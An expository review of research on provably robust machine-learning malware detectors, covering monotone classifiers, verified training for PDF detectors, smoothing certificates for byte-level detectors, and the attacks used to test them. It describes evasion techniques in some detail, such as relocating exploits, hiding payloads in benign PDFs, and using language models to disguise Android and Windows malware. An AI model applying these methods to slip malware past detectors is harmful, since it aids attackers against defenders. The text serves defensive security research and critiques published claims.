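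Monotonicity is a global property, so it still holds for later exploits, but it guarantees only that adding content won't hide a file the detector already catches. The monotone detector of Incer and colleagues missed 38% of the malware in its temporal test, and those files needed no added content to evade it.

Monotonicity was also almost the only global property that anyone had managed to train into a classifier. The 2021 study looked for a method that could handle others, such as limits on how far an easily changed feature can move the score. Adversarial retraining on local versions of a global property was not enough. On a dataset of spam links, an attack still found violations of the global property in every retrained network.

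### Repairing a classifier one counterexample at a time

The classifier in the 2021 study is an ensemble of logic rules. Each rule has conditions and a value, as in "if the page has fewer than two background tasks, add −1.99". The score is the sum of the values of all rules whose conditions hold, and the classifier labels the input malicious if the score is zero or more. Any decision tree can be written this way, with one rule for each leaf.

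Training goes through these steps:

1. A standard algorithm adds a small decision tree to the rules to improve accuracy, ignoring the property.
2. A verifier looks for two inputs that together violate the property. It represents each condition by a yes-or-no variable for each input, adds the requirement that the pair violate the property, and gives the problem to an optimisation program. If no solution exists, the property holds for all inputs. Otherwise, the solution is a counterexample.
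3. The training program turns the counterexample into a constraint on the values of the rules.
4. It retrains the classifier for one pass through the data under all the constraints collected so far, then returns to step 2.

When the verifier finds no more counterexamples, the algorithm adds the next tree and the process starts again.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this 2021 method with cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly uses a visitor's computer to mine cryptocurrency. One of the example's two features is whether the page uses WebAssembly, which lets browsers run code very fast. The other is the number of web workers, or background tasks. The property is that adding workers must never lower the score. In the table below, −1.99 comes from the paper and the other values are invented.

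| Uses WebAssembly | Web workers | Value before repair | Value after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0 or 1 | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| no | 2 or more | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| yes | 0 or 1 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| yes | 2 or more | 0.90 | 1.20 |

The verifier finds that a page with WebAssembly and one worker scores 1.50, but only 0.90 with three workers. The training program therefore requires the value in the third row to be no higher than the value in the fourth. After each training update, it moves the values to the nearest ones that satisfy this constraint, so 1.50 and 0.90 both become 1.20. The verifier then finds no violation, because adding workers no longer lowers the score.

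The counterexample involved pages with one and three workers, but the constraint covers any number of workers because all pages with two or more trigger the same rule. A limited number of repairs can therefore establish a property for infinitely many inputs. The algorithm always stops, but it may not find a classifier that satisfies the constraints.

The most demanding experiment involved 40,000 Twitter accounts, some of which posted spam. The classifier had to satisfy five global properties at once. Several of these properties concern features that a spammer can change with little time or money, such as the length of the profile description.

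- **Monotonicity:** the score must not fall when, for example, a larger share of tweets contains links, and must not rise when the account has more followers.
- **Stability:** changing one low-cost feature may move the score by at most 8.
- **High confidence:** if the classifier is at least 98% confident that an account is spam, changing one low-cost feature can't reverse the verdict.
- **Redundancy:** reversing such a verdict requires changes to low-cost features from at least two different groups.
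- **Small neighbourhood:** if every feature moves by at most a tenth of its standard deviation, the score may change by at most 5.

The rule about followers is meant to make evasion expensive, because a spammer who wants a lower score has to pay for more followers. The researchers looked at 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum and found that prices rose with the number of followers.

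An ordinary boosted-tree classifier caught 87.0% of the spam accounts, with a false positive rate of 2.3%. The classifier with all five properties caught 81.6%, with a false positive rate of 2.4%. The share of spam accounts missed therefore rose from 13.0% to 18.4%, an increase of about two-fifths.

Two of the five properties are also quite loose, since they allow the score to change by 5 or 8. On the usual scale, 98% confidence corresponds to a score of about 3.9, so a change that large can reverse even a verdict the classifier is very sure of. Tighter limits make the classifier less accurate. When the researchers trained for stability alone, reducing the limit from 8 to 2 lowered detection from 86.0% to 83.3% and raised the FPR from 2.1% to 2.9%. For monotonicity alone, an older method, boosted trees with a built-in constraint, did better than the logic rules, with 86.7% detection against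 83.2% and fewer false alarms.

The study tested three datasets, on cryptojacking, spam accounts and spam links, but none on PDF malware. They had 7, 15 and 25 features, and the median training times were 25 minutes, 29 hours and three days, compared with about a minute for ordinary boosted trees. The verifier's search for counterexamples took most of this time, so it is unclear whether the method would be practical with Hidost's 3,514 features.

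### Is every robust detector monotone underneath?

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, start from what attackers can do to a program instead of from its features. Let M be the set of transformations available to an attacker. They write

P ≼ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into program P′ using transformations in M

This relation is a preorder because every program can be turned into itself, and if P can be turned into P′ and P′ into P″, then P can be turned into P″. Two programs may be unrelated, or each may be convertible into the other. A detector is robust if no program it classifies as malicious can be turned into one it classifies as benign.

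They prove that a detector is robust if the transformations in M can never lower a feature and the classifier is monotone. The proof is the same as for insertion, but M can include other edits, such as replacing one system call with an equivalent one.

They also claim the converse, that every robust detector can be split into a preprocessing step and a monotone classifier. If so, developers who found the right preprocessing could in principle use monotone classifiers without losing any accuracy.

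The split exists, but it is much less informative than it sounds, because the preprocessing can contain the whole detector. The proof builds the preprocessing from the robust detector itself, by ranking feature vectors by the detector's scores. In the simplest case, the preprocessing computes the detector's score and the monotone part returns it unchanged.

Detectors that aren't robust can be split the same way. For the two-clue detector, the preprocessing would compute 3·J − 0.4·B and the monotone part would return the result. Adding eight benign-looking paths would still let the malware evade detection.

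The split is informative about robustness only if the attacker also can't lower the preprocessed value. The proof includes this claim for the score, but it doesn't follow from the definition of robustness. A detector whose score falls from 5 to 3 after an insertion is still robust if the threshold is zero and the score never falls further. The argument works if the preprocessing returns the verdict, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. But then its conclusion is just the definition of robustness, that an attacker can't change a robust detector's verdict from 1 to 0.

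*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites this work as showing that monotonicity is sufficient and necessary for robustness to added content. Monotonicity is necessary only for the verdict, not for the score or the way the classifier uses its original features. A developer who wants a robust detector still has to find features whose values attackers can't lower.

### Choosing such features or learning them

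For their certified detector, Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features of Windows programs that are hard to lower without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. The guarantee therefore depends on the attacker not having the source code. People who rent malware from its developers often don't have it, but the developers do, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

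Their other detector, ERDALT, learns combinations of features from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces a call to CreateFile with a call to CreateFileEx, one count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT's first layer is trained to find weighted sums that no attack in the training examples lowers, and a monotone network uses these sums to classify the file.

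ERDALT would be provably robust if its training data had covered every possible effect of the attacker's transformations on the features, and if its first layer handled all of them correctly. This requires the number of possible effects to be finite. In practice, ERDALT was trained on 1,033 altered files, and the same edit can affect files differently. For example, adding a thousand bytes changes the byte frequencies of a small program much more than those of a large one. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT only empirically robust.

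They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had recognised. The table gives the percentage of those files that the detector still recognised under all eight attacks. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing would give 50%. EMBER is a widely used set of several thousand features.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Withstood all attacks |
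|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone network (certified) | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0 | 100 |
| Monotone boosted trees (certified) | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2 | 100 |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6 | 82.0 |
| Monotone network | EMBER | 87.4 | 71.5 |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 85.5 | 100 |
| Random forest | EMBER, without features that attacks lowered | 95.2 | 100 |

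The certified detectors are poor at distinguishing malware from benign programs. An ordinary random forest using the same 40 features is far more accurate, and only 3 of the 200 files evaded it. However, its robustness is unproven, and a better attack might find many more files that evade it.

The monotone network on EMBER features did worse than the ordinary one on both measures. Many EMBER features are frequencies, which an attacker can lower by adding other content, so monotonicity gave no guarantee. ERDALT fixed much of this, but a simpler method, training a random forest on only the features that no example attack had lowered, gave a higher AUC and resisted the attacks better. Even the 100% results come from only 200 files, so they don't rule out evasion rates of about 1%.

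Herzog and colleagues try to reduce the loss of accuracy with MalSets, a different design that they tested on Android apps. Many detectors add up the contributions of all features, so benign features can cancel out malicious ones. MalSets takes the maximum instead. In the two-clue example, a script contributes 3 and each benign-looking path contributes −0.4. With eight such paths, the sum is −0.2, but the maximum is still 3. The full system computes many such maximums and combines them using only non-negative weights, which makes the final score monotone.

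MalSets also uses a general text model to interpret feature names, so it can use features that first appear after training. In the test period, 85% of the distinct features had never occurred in the training year. Herzog and colleagues report that MalSets performed as well as the best existing detectors on unaltered apps, and that none of their five attacks evaded it, even when the attacker knew the whole model and could add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps. However, the attacks could only add features, not remove or disguise existing code. They updated the model every month, and it needed no new verification after each update because the guarantee comes from its structure.

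## Does verified training raise the cost for attackers who ignore the property?

A robustness proof covers only the edits specified in the property, and real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those edits. Chen and colleagues nevertheless expect a verified detector to make an unbounded attacker's work harder. They reason that any sequence of edits a program like EvadeML tries consists of insertions and deletions. If training rules out every evasion that needs only one insertion or deletion, the attacker has to find a longer sequence, and there are far more long sequences than short ones.

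Suppose, as a made-up example, that an attacker can choose from 100 edits and exactly one sequence of edits gets the file past the detector. If the sequence has one edit, the attacker needs at most 100 tries. If it has three and the detector returns only a verdict, the attacker may need up to a million (100^3). But if the detector also returns its score, and the score falls a little with each correct edit, the attacker can find the edits one at a time in at most 300 tries. Going from one edit to three therefore multiplies the maximum number of tries by 10,000 without the score and by 3 with it. Both of the evolutionary attacks that Chen and colleagues ran receive the score.

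### What the proof guarantees outside the property

If properties A and B both hold for a malicious file, neither deletions within one branch nor insertions within one branch can hide it. An evasive version must either change at least two branches or both add and remove features. In both cases at least two features differ from the original, and nothing more is proved about an unbounded attacker. The guarantee is even weaker when measured in EvadeML's steps, because a single replacement both deletes and inserts, and could defeat a detector that satisfies both properties.

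Only experiments can show whether verified training increases the effort attackers need beyond this minimum. It could even make evasion easier, because training a classifier to resist one kind of attack can make it more vulnerable to another. Robust B, for example, withstands deletions less well than the ordinary network, so an attacker who tries deletions first might evade it more easily.

### Five unbounded attackers

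Chen and colleagues tested their detectors against five attackers who did not have to respect any of the properties.

| Attacker | Access to the detector | What the attacker changes | Working malware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | everything, including the weights | any features, in either direction | no, only feature vectors |
| Optimisation | everything | the fewest features that evade a monotone classifier | no, only feature vectors |
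| Evolutionary | features, type of model, verdict and score | objects in the file, at random | yes, checked in a sandbox |
| Adaptive evolutionary | the same, plus knowledge of the defence | objects in the file, with edits aimed at the defence | yes, checked in a sandbox |
| Reverse mimicry | none needed | a benign file, which receives the malicious payload | yes, checked in a sandbox |

The study measures success by estimated robust accuracy (ERA). None of its five attackers both knows the weights and produces working malware, because those who know the weights do not try to keep the malware working. An attacker with both advantages would presumably do better than any of the five.

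### A random search for working files

The evolutionary attacker used a strengthened version of EvadeML. It worked in rounds, starting with the 495 malicious PDFs that the sandbox could recognise and retrying the ones it had not yet disguised until none were left. Each round ran for up to 20 generations per file, with 48 altered copies in each generation.

A mutation is one edit by this program. For each seed file, Chen and colleagues recorded the shortest sequence of mutations that led to an evasive version and the number of features that changed. The next table gives the results and the false positive rate (FPR) for four detectors.

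| Detector | FPR (%) | Mutations, hardest seed | Feature changes, easiest seed | Feature changes, hardest seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07 | 2 | 49 | 133 |
| Retrained A+B | 0.15 | 6 | 39 | 252 |
| Ensemble A+B | 0.26 | 7 | 134 | 300 |
| Robust A+B | 0.56 | 43 | 159 | 475 |

The search eventually evaded all four detectors on every seed. Against the ordinary network, one mutation was enough for all but about two of the 495 files, which fits its verified robust accuracy (VRA) of 0 for insertions in one branch. Against Robust A+B, half the seeds took 11 mutations or fewer, and 63% took 15 or fewer. The same program needed much longer sequences when simple insertions and deletions were mostly blocked, which supports the hypothesis in its most direct test.

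The property that made the difference is harder to identify. Ensemble A+B has about the same VRA as Robust A+B for deletions in one branch and a higher VRA for insertions in one branch, but the search evaded it within seven mutations. Chen and colleagues point to deletions in two branches, where Robust A+B has a far higher VRA than the ensemble. The retrained network also does well on those deletions, but it has no proof for insertions, and the search evaded it within six mutations. A detector may need all of these properties at once to resist the search, but four detectors are too few to establish that.

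The false positive rates also make the results harder to interpret, because they rise in the same order as the mutation counts. A detector that flags more files of every kind should be harder to evade for that reason alone. Someone could test this by lowering the ordinary network's threshold until it also flagged 0.56% of benign files, then running the same search against it. Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison, so part of the gain they credit to verified training may come from simply flagging more files.

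Evading each detector took between three days and two weeks on one desktop computer, but the paper does not report which detector took longest. If the ordinary network took three days and Robust A+B took two weeks, the time per seed rose from about 9 minutes to about 41. That is less than a fivefold increase, although the longest sequence of mutations became more than 20 times longer.

### Attacks aimed at the defence

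The same search made little progress against the monotone classifiers and Robust A+B+E, the network trained for insertions in every branch as well as for A and B. It learned to lower the score by deleting content, but it sometimes deleted the exploit too. Such a failure may only mean that the attack was poorly suited to the detector, so Chen and colleagues designed a separate attack for each of their three strongest models.

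The monotone classifier with 100 trees has the broadest guarantee in the study, but the adaptive attacker evaded it with very little effort. A monotone classifier never lowers its score when content is added, so an attacker has to remove something suspicious without disabling the malware. The attack does this by moving the exploit to another part of the file. One such move was enough for about 70% of the seeds. The easiest seed needed one feature change, and none needed more than 10.

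The same caution applies to MalSets, the monotone Android detector, which has a perfect record against attacks that only add content. Herzog and colleagues describe removal and obfuscation as feasible but leave them out of scope, so that record doesn't show how MalSets would handle a moved exploit.

For Robust A+B, the adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to scatter its insertions and deletions over different branches, because properties A and B cover only one branch at a time. This lowered the median number of mutations per evasion from 11 to 8, a drop of about 27%, but raised the median number of changed features from 228 to 289, an increase of about 27%.

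Chen and colleagues give no separate result for how Robust A+B performs when an attacker moves the exploit, because they regard properties A and B as covering that attack. Neither property covers a removal and an addition together, so the attack's effect on Robust A+B is unknown.

Robust A+B+E was the hardest network to evade. After three weeks, an attack that combined moving and scattering had still not evaded it on 44% of the seeds. The evasive files the attack did find took up to 14 mutations. By the end of the three weeks, the genetic search had stalled in what Chen and colleagues call premature convergence, meaning that it had settled on one kind of solution too early and stopped finding better ones. They say the attack needs further improvement to evade the network fully, so a better search could lower the 44% figure.

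### Hiding the payload in a benign document

Reverse mimicry needs no search and no feedback from the detector, so an attacker can prepare the files once and send them to anyone. Chen and colleagues moved the payloads of their seeds into a benign file, and 250 of the resulting files still behaved maliciously in the sandbox. Many of the others failed because the payload depended on objects that had not been moved with it.

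| Detector | FPR (%) | Reverse-mimicry files detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07 | 0 |
| Retrained A+B | 0.15 | 0 |
| Ensemble A+B | 0.26 | 0 |
| Robust A+B | 0.56 | 0 |
| Monotone, 100 trees | 1.78 | 48.8 |
| Robust A+B+E | 1.89 | 50.8 |

Verified training made reverse mimicry no harder against Robust A+B. An attacker who knows about reverse mimicry can skip the 8 or 11 mutations and evade the network at the first attempt. How hard a detector is to evade depends on the easiest attack that works, so this result matters more than the long mutation sequences in the evolutionary experiments.

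The two detectors that caught about half of the files are the ones designed to withstand insertions everywhere. This makes sense because a benign document with a payload inside looks much like a malicious file with a lot of benign content added. Chen and colleagues take the result as a sign that verified training can help outside the properties it covers. They also note that Robust A+B+E detected 2 percentage points more of the files than the monotone classifier, but the difference between 127 and 122 detections out of 250 is too small to count as an advantage.

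### White-box attacks on feature vectors

Chen and colleagues gave the gradient attacker up to 200,000 iterations. It evaded the ordinary network on every test file with at most 19 feature changes. The attacker needed up to 36 changes against Robust A, which was trained only for deletions in one branch, and up to 68 against Robust A+B+E. Robust A+B still detected 7.38% of the malware when the attack ended, compared with 0.32% for the retrained network. The abstract's claim of 7% higher robust accuracy against unrestricted white-box attacks comes from this difference.

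The gradient attack limited to property E evaded Robust A+B on every test file, which contradicts the claim. An unbounded attacker can use the same vectors, so the share of malware that withstands unrestricted changes is 0%, the same as for the ordinary network. The unbounded attack did not find all of these vectors, and it made no further progress against Robust A+B after its first 60 iterations.

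The gradient attack also succeeded with far fewer changes than the evolutionary search. With a limit of 15 changed features, it evaded Robust A+B on 89% of the malware, while even the easiest seed in the evolutionary search took 159. The evolutionary search changes many features because it pastes in whole objects from benign documents, and each object may bring dozens of paths with it. Its large feature counts therefore do not show that evading the detector requires so many changes.

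Monotone classifiers look even weaker by this measure. The optimisation attack needed at most 15 changes for any file, and at most six for the classifier with only 10 trees. Chen and colleagues conclude that Robust A+B is more robust because it still detects 10.54% of the malware at 15 changes. But that figure comes from a gradient attack, which chooses promising changes step by step and may miss a smaller set that works. The optimisation attack looks for the smallest possible number of changes, so it might find evasive vectors for the remaining 10.54% if it were run on the network.

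Very few of these vectors led to working malware. Chen and colleagues tried to build real PDFs from 495 of them for each detector. The next table gives the percentage of attacks each detector withstood at three stages. In the last column, an attack counts as successful only if the detector classifies the PDF as benign and the PDF is still malicious in the sandbox.

| Detector | Feature vectors | Rebuilt PDFs | Rebuilt PDFs that still had to be malicious |
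|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0 | 28.48 | 98.78 |
| Robust C | 0 | 5.86 | 74.55 |
| Robust A+B | 7.38 | 99.80 | 100 |
| Robust A+B+E | 0 | 40.61 | 87.88 |

The last column can't be used to rank the detectors, because the attack broke most of the malware it modified. Only six of the 495 files got past the ordinary network and still did harm, giving it an ERA of 98.78%. That is higher than the ERA of Robust A+B+E, which missed about 60 working files, even though the evolutionary search evaded the ordinary network on nearly every seed with one mutation.

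The middle column is more informative about Robust A+B. The gradient attack found evasive vectors for more than 90% of the malware, but nearly all of the PDFs built from them were detected, whether or not they still worked. Many vectors do not correspond to any possible file, so the rebuilt PDF often has different features from the ones the attack planned. For this network, evasive vectors seem hard to reach by editing a PDF in this simple way, though the evolutionary attack shows that they can be reached in other ways.

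### Feature changes, mutations and money

The abstract of the PDF study states that attackers need "up to 10 times" larger L0 distance (the number of changed features) and 21 times more mutations to evade the robust model. Both figures depend on the choice of comparison. The 21 comes from dividing the 43 mutations needed for the hardest seed against Robust A+B by the 2 needed for the hardest seed against the ordinary network. Other baselines and measures give much smaller ratios for the same attack.

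| Robust A+B compared with | Ratio of mutations, hardest seed | Ratio of feature changes, hardest seed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 21.5 | 3.6 |
| Retrained A+B | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| Ensemble A+B | 6.1 | 1.6 |

The retrained network is the natural alternative for a developer who wants some protection without a proof. Compared with that network, verified training increased the number of feature changes needed for the hardest seed by less than a factor of two, and it produced more false alarms.

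The factor of 10 for L0 distance comes from the adaptive attacks on Robust A+B and the monotone classifier. Here the published numbers would support a larger ratio, since the easiest seed against Robust A+B took 263 feature changes, 26 times as many as the hardest seed against the monotone classifier. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at 10. They also report that the attack on Robust A+B needed only 3.7 times as many mutations as the attack on the monotone classifier.

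The two measures differ so much because the attacks use different kinds of edit. Moving an exploit changes a few features, while pasting in benign content can change dozens. For Robust A+B, the ratio of the medians is about 21 features per mutation in the original search and 36 in the scattered one. A program can copy a large object as easily as a small one, so the number of features each edit changes matters little to an attacker.

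*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) makes a more general objection to distances of this kind. They assume that every feature costs the same to change and that raising a feature costs as much as lowering it. The paper proposes a total in which each feature can have its own price in each direction:

cost = sum, over all changed features, of the price of changing that feature in that direction

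L0 distance is the special case of a weighted distance in which every change has a weight of 1. For a malicious PDF, adding a /Metadata entry should have a weight near zero, while deleting the script should have a prohibitively large weight because it would make the attack worthless. With weights like these, a few hundred pasted features could total less than one careful change to the exploit. But someone has to set the weights, and they will differ between attackers.

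The number of mutations reflects the attacker's effort more closely, but it includes only the steps in the successful sequence. Most of the work in a search goes into the copies that failed, each of which had to run in a sandbox. The number of files submitted to the detector, which Chen and colleagues do not report, would be a better measure, especially for a service that limits submissions or watches for repeated variants of one file.

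They also did not test an attacker who sees only the verdict, although they mention that such attacks exist. Verified training may help most against this kind of attacker. Without a score, the attacker gets no sign of progress until the whole sequence of mutations is right, so a sequence of eight could be far harder to find than a single mutation.

### Later attacks on the same network

In *VAPD* (2025), Liu, Ming and colleagues attacked Robust A+B+E again and compared it with their own detector, which learns only from benign PDFs. The detector compresses a file's features, tries to reconstruct them, and flags the file if the reconstruction is poor. The table gives the percentage of malware that each detector still caught under attack.

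| Attack | Hidost | PDFrate | Robust A+B+E | VAPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive evolutionary | 0 | 0 | 44 | 94 |
| Reverse mimicry | 0 | 14 | 53 | 89 |
| Gradient, no limit on changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |

The results for Robust A+B+E agree closely with the original study, including the 44% under the adaptive attack and the 68 feature changes after which the gradient attack had succeeded on every file. This agreement suggests the numbers are reproducible, but Liu and colleagues kept the original configuration of the adaptive attack, which tends to stall. The results also don't settle whether VAPD is better. Its false positive rate on Contagio files was lower, 0.85% compared with 1.89%, but it was tested against an evolutionary attack that other researchers had designed to defeat a different detector. An attack tailored to VAPD might be considerably more effective.

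Chen and colleagues also tried MalGAN, in which a neural network learns from another detector's verdicts how to disguise feature vectors. It evaded Robust A+B+E on only 0.8% of the malware. They say MalGAN only inserts features, which would make it a bounded attacker under property E. Robust A+B+E has a VRA of 88.99% for that property, so we would expect a low evasion rate from the proof, and the result adds little evidence about unbounded attackers.

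The VAPD experiments partly address the question of false alarms. Liu and colleagues varied the thresholds of four other anomaly detectors and measured how many reverse-mimicry files they caught. None caught any while its false positive rate was below 10%. One caught them all at a rate of about 20%, and two others needed more than 70%. So accepting a few more false alarms does not necessarily protect against hidden payloads, which counts in favour of Robust A+B+E. Still, these detectors are very different from Robust A+B+E, and testing the ordinary PDF network with a lower threshold would settle the question.

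Such comparisons can be misleading. After Liu and colleagues added evasive files to PDFrate's training data, the retrained classifier caught 87% of the reverse-mimicry files, up from 14%, with a false positive rate of only 0.26% on Contagio files. But it flagged more than half of the benign files in their other collection of PDFs.

*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, which shares some of its researchers with the VAPD study, tested the published weights of Robust A+B+E. Liu and colleagues flipped features directly, without building PDFs. Their gradient attack succeeded on every file, while a genetic search limited to 1,000 queries left 81% of the malware detected. A competing detector, a support vector machine retrained on evasive examples with special attention to features the malware needs, still detected 94% under the gradient attack and 71% under the genetic one, so which detector did better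 depended on the attack. Limiting queries is a useful step towards a realistic measure of attacker effort, but the experiment did not include the ordinary network, so it cannot show how much verified training had added.

### When attackers guess better

All the evolutionary results measure how much work it takes a program to evade detection by editing files more or less at random. An attacker who knows roughly what benign files look like may need far fewer attempts. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) tested this idea with a system called LAMLAD, in which one large language model proposes changes to an app's features and another analyses the result to guide the next attempt. The system can also look up relevant information as it works. Against three Android detectors, it succeeded up to 97% of the time, with an average of three attempts per evasive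 example. Retraining the detectors on such examples reduced its success rate by more than 30% on average.

Three attempts is far fewer than the thousands of copies a genetic search can go through. However, LAMLAD changes feature representations, and the PDF experiments show how few evasive vectors may turn into working malware. The prompts are meant to preserve the malicious function, but that is a weaker check than running each altered app.

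*LLMalMorph* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the source code of Windows malware, which people then have to compile and debug. The paper describes the improvements in evasion as marginal, and some variants compiled but had lost part of their function. On its measure of preserved function, the best sample scored 86% and 89% for two antivirus detectors, while one type of rewriting that reduced detection often damaged three other samples. Windows code took the most human effort because the model handled the system's long and complicated function calls poorly. The tool did not search for weaknesses in any particular detector, so its modest results are weak evidence of what a language model could do if guided by a detector's score.

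Neither system handles PDFs, where adding pages or metadata is much easier than rewriting a program. If a language model could find, within a few attempts, the eight or so edits that typically defeat Robust A+B, the longer sequences would add almost no work for an attacker. Testing this would require running such a system against the ordinary and the verified network at the same false positive rate, and counting both the attempts and the modified files that still work.

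## What can be guaranteed for detectors that read executables?

The proofs for PDFs start from a box, which gives each feature a lowest and a highest value and leaves most features fixed. MalConv and similar detectors instead take the program file itself as input, as a list of up to two million bytes, each with a value from 0 to 255. Inserting one byte near the start of a program moves every later byte one place along, so almost every position in the list can take a new value. A box for this edit would have to let almost every position take any value, so it would contain nearly every program of that length, including the benign ones, and no useful detector could call them all malicious.

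The sections of a Windows program resemble the branches of a PDF, but a detector that reads raw bytes has no separate inputs for each section, as Hidost does for each branch. Byte values are also codes rather than quantities, so neighbouring values can stand for unrelated instructions, and a range of values does not describe similar programs. Networks without negative weights can resist added bytes without using a box, but MalConv missed four times as much unaltered malware when its weights were restricted in this way.

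Randomized smoothing runs an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, on many altered copies of a file and takes the majority verdict. An edit to the file can change only a limited share of the votes, so if the majority is large enough, the verdict can't change. The proof depends only on the vote counts, so the base classifier can be of any type or size.

### Giving each part of the file a vote

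*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses de-randomized smoothing, a version of smoothing with no randomness. The detector cuts the file into windows of equal length, and MalConv classifies each window separately. MalConv is trained on single windows, each labelled with the class of the file it came from. The file is assigned the class that the majority of its windows receive, and a tie counts as malicious.

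Suppose m windows vote "malicious" and b vote "benign", and an attacker overwrites bytes in at most d windows. In the worst case, all d windows had voted "malicious" and now vote "benign":

malicious votes after the attack ≥ m − d

benign votes after the attack ≤ b + d

Each lost window therefore costs two votes of the lead, one from each side of the count. The verdict stands if

m − b > 2d

An unbroken run of p changed bytes can touch at most ⌈p/w⌉ + 1 windows of w bytes, where the brackets mean rounding up. The 1 is added because the run may begin partway through a window.

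For example, a program of 2 million bytes might be cut into 20 windows of 100,000 bytes, with 15 votes for "malicious" and 5 for "benign". The verdict withstands any change to four windows, which would at worst leave 11 votes against 9. By the formula, even an attacker who knows everything about the model could overwrite 300,000 consecutive bytes with any content and the file would still be caught. Because ties count as malicious, the verdict would also withstand a change to five windows, or 400,000 consecutive bytes. Changing six windows could reverse the verdict, with 9 votes against 11.

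That limit applies only to bytes in one unbroken run. The certificate gives no protection against six changed bytes if each falls in a different window. It assumes that any change to a window may flip its vote, although most single-byte changes probably would not.

With more, shorter windows, an attack affects a smaller share of the votes, but each vote is based on less evidence. The table gives results for a two-megabyte input. Certified accuracy is the share of test files, malicious and benign, that the detector classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any change to two windows.

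| Windows | Longest replaced run covered | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (plain MalConv) | | 98.61 | |
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.18 | 12.20 |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.79 | 40.85 |
| 12 | 171 KB | 95.88 | 46.21 |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.30 | 49.17 |
| 20 | 102 KB | 91.15 | 52.68 |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.24 | 53.97 |

The permitted run gets shorter from row to row, so the last column does not rank the rows fairly. Small files also lower the figures. Withstanding a change to two windows requires a lead of at least four votes, so a file must extend into at least four windows, because DRSM ignores windows that contain only padding. When DRSM uses four windows, no program under 1.5 megabytes can get a certificate, however clearly malicious it is.

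Saha and colleagues also report certified accuracies of 37% to 64% for their detectors against a replaced run of 200 kilobytes. Both ends of that range conflict with the table. The four-window detector reaches only 12.2% at that length, and no detector's certified accuracy can be higher for a 200-kilobyte run than for a shorter one.

In attacks using 200 malicious programs per detector, DRSM was much more robust than its certificates guarantee. Appending bytes to the file fooled MalConv 82.5% of the time, but it fooled the DRSM detectors with four and eight windows only 10% and 7% of the time. Another attack, which falls outside the guarantee, moves instructions throughout the program. It fooled MalConv 89.5% of the time and the DRSM detectors between 1% and 42% of the time. None of these attackers tried to alter every window, which Saha and colleagues describe as challenging but feasible.

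### When an insertion moves everything after it

Saha and colleagues allow the attacker to insert bytes, but the vote count does not cover most insertions. In the example with 20 windows, suppose someone inserts 1,000 bytes at the start of the third window. All later content shifts by 1,000 bytes, so windows 3 to 20 all change, but the formula counts at most two changed windows. Many of the votes would probably stay the same, because each of the 18 windows keeps 99% of its old content. However, a proof that allows for two changed windows does not guarantee the result when 18 change.

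Gibert and colleagues found a simple remedy. Before cutting up the file, their detector pads the headers and every section with zeros until each fills a whole number of windows. A newly inserted section then occupies windows of its own, and the other sections keep exactly the same windows as before. Insertion is also a weaker attack than overwriting under this scheme. A new window can add a benign vote, but it takes no malicious vote away, so it reduces the lead by one instead of two. For an insertion of p bytes, their certificate requires

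m − b ≥ ⌈p/w⌉ + 1

This formula is slightly too lenient when new bytes share a window with old ones. Take a section of 1,023 bytes cut into windows of 512, with both windows voting "malicious". The lead is 2, which is enough under the formula to withstand two added bytes. But if someone enlarges the section by two bytes, the first alters the second window and the second opens a third window. The vote can then change from 2–0 to 1–2, and the classifier labels the file benign. Adding a new section also means editing the header that lists the sections, which can flip another vote. Requiring a slightly larger lead would fix both problems and would barely change the results for files with hundreds of windows.

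The next table gives those results for MalConv with windows of 512 bytes. Sizes are percentages of the original file, and the other columns show certified accuracy.

| Size of the change | Bytes replaced | Bytes inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.49 | 94.94 |
| 30% | 80.46 | 91.57 |
| 40% | 62.49 | 88.49 |
| 50% | 0 | 85.57 |
| 90% | 0 | 43.06 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the vote count. Even if every window votes "malicious", an attacker who overwrites half of the windows can produce a tie, and the overwritten run may touch one more window. An attacker who inserts as much content as the file already had can also produce a tie with the votes from the new windows.

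On unaltered test files, the certified detector was about as accurate as plain MalConv (96.06% versus 96.96%). After Gibert and colleagues added sections from benign programs to 500 malicious files, plain MalConv caught 26.2% of them and the certified detector caught 96.2%. Under an attack that combined several kinds of insertion, plain MalConv caught 33.0% and the certified detector caught 85.2%. The vote count alone was enough to certify the verdict for 81.6% of the files in that last test.

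### Deleting bytes at random

An alternative is edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another. It does not depend on byte positions, so inserting one byte at the start of a program gives a distance of 1, even though everything after it moves.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness within a given edit distance. Its detector makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte of each copy with a fixed probability p. In the main experiments p is between 90% and 99.9%, so the base classifier is trained and run on small random samples of the program's bytes, in their original order.

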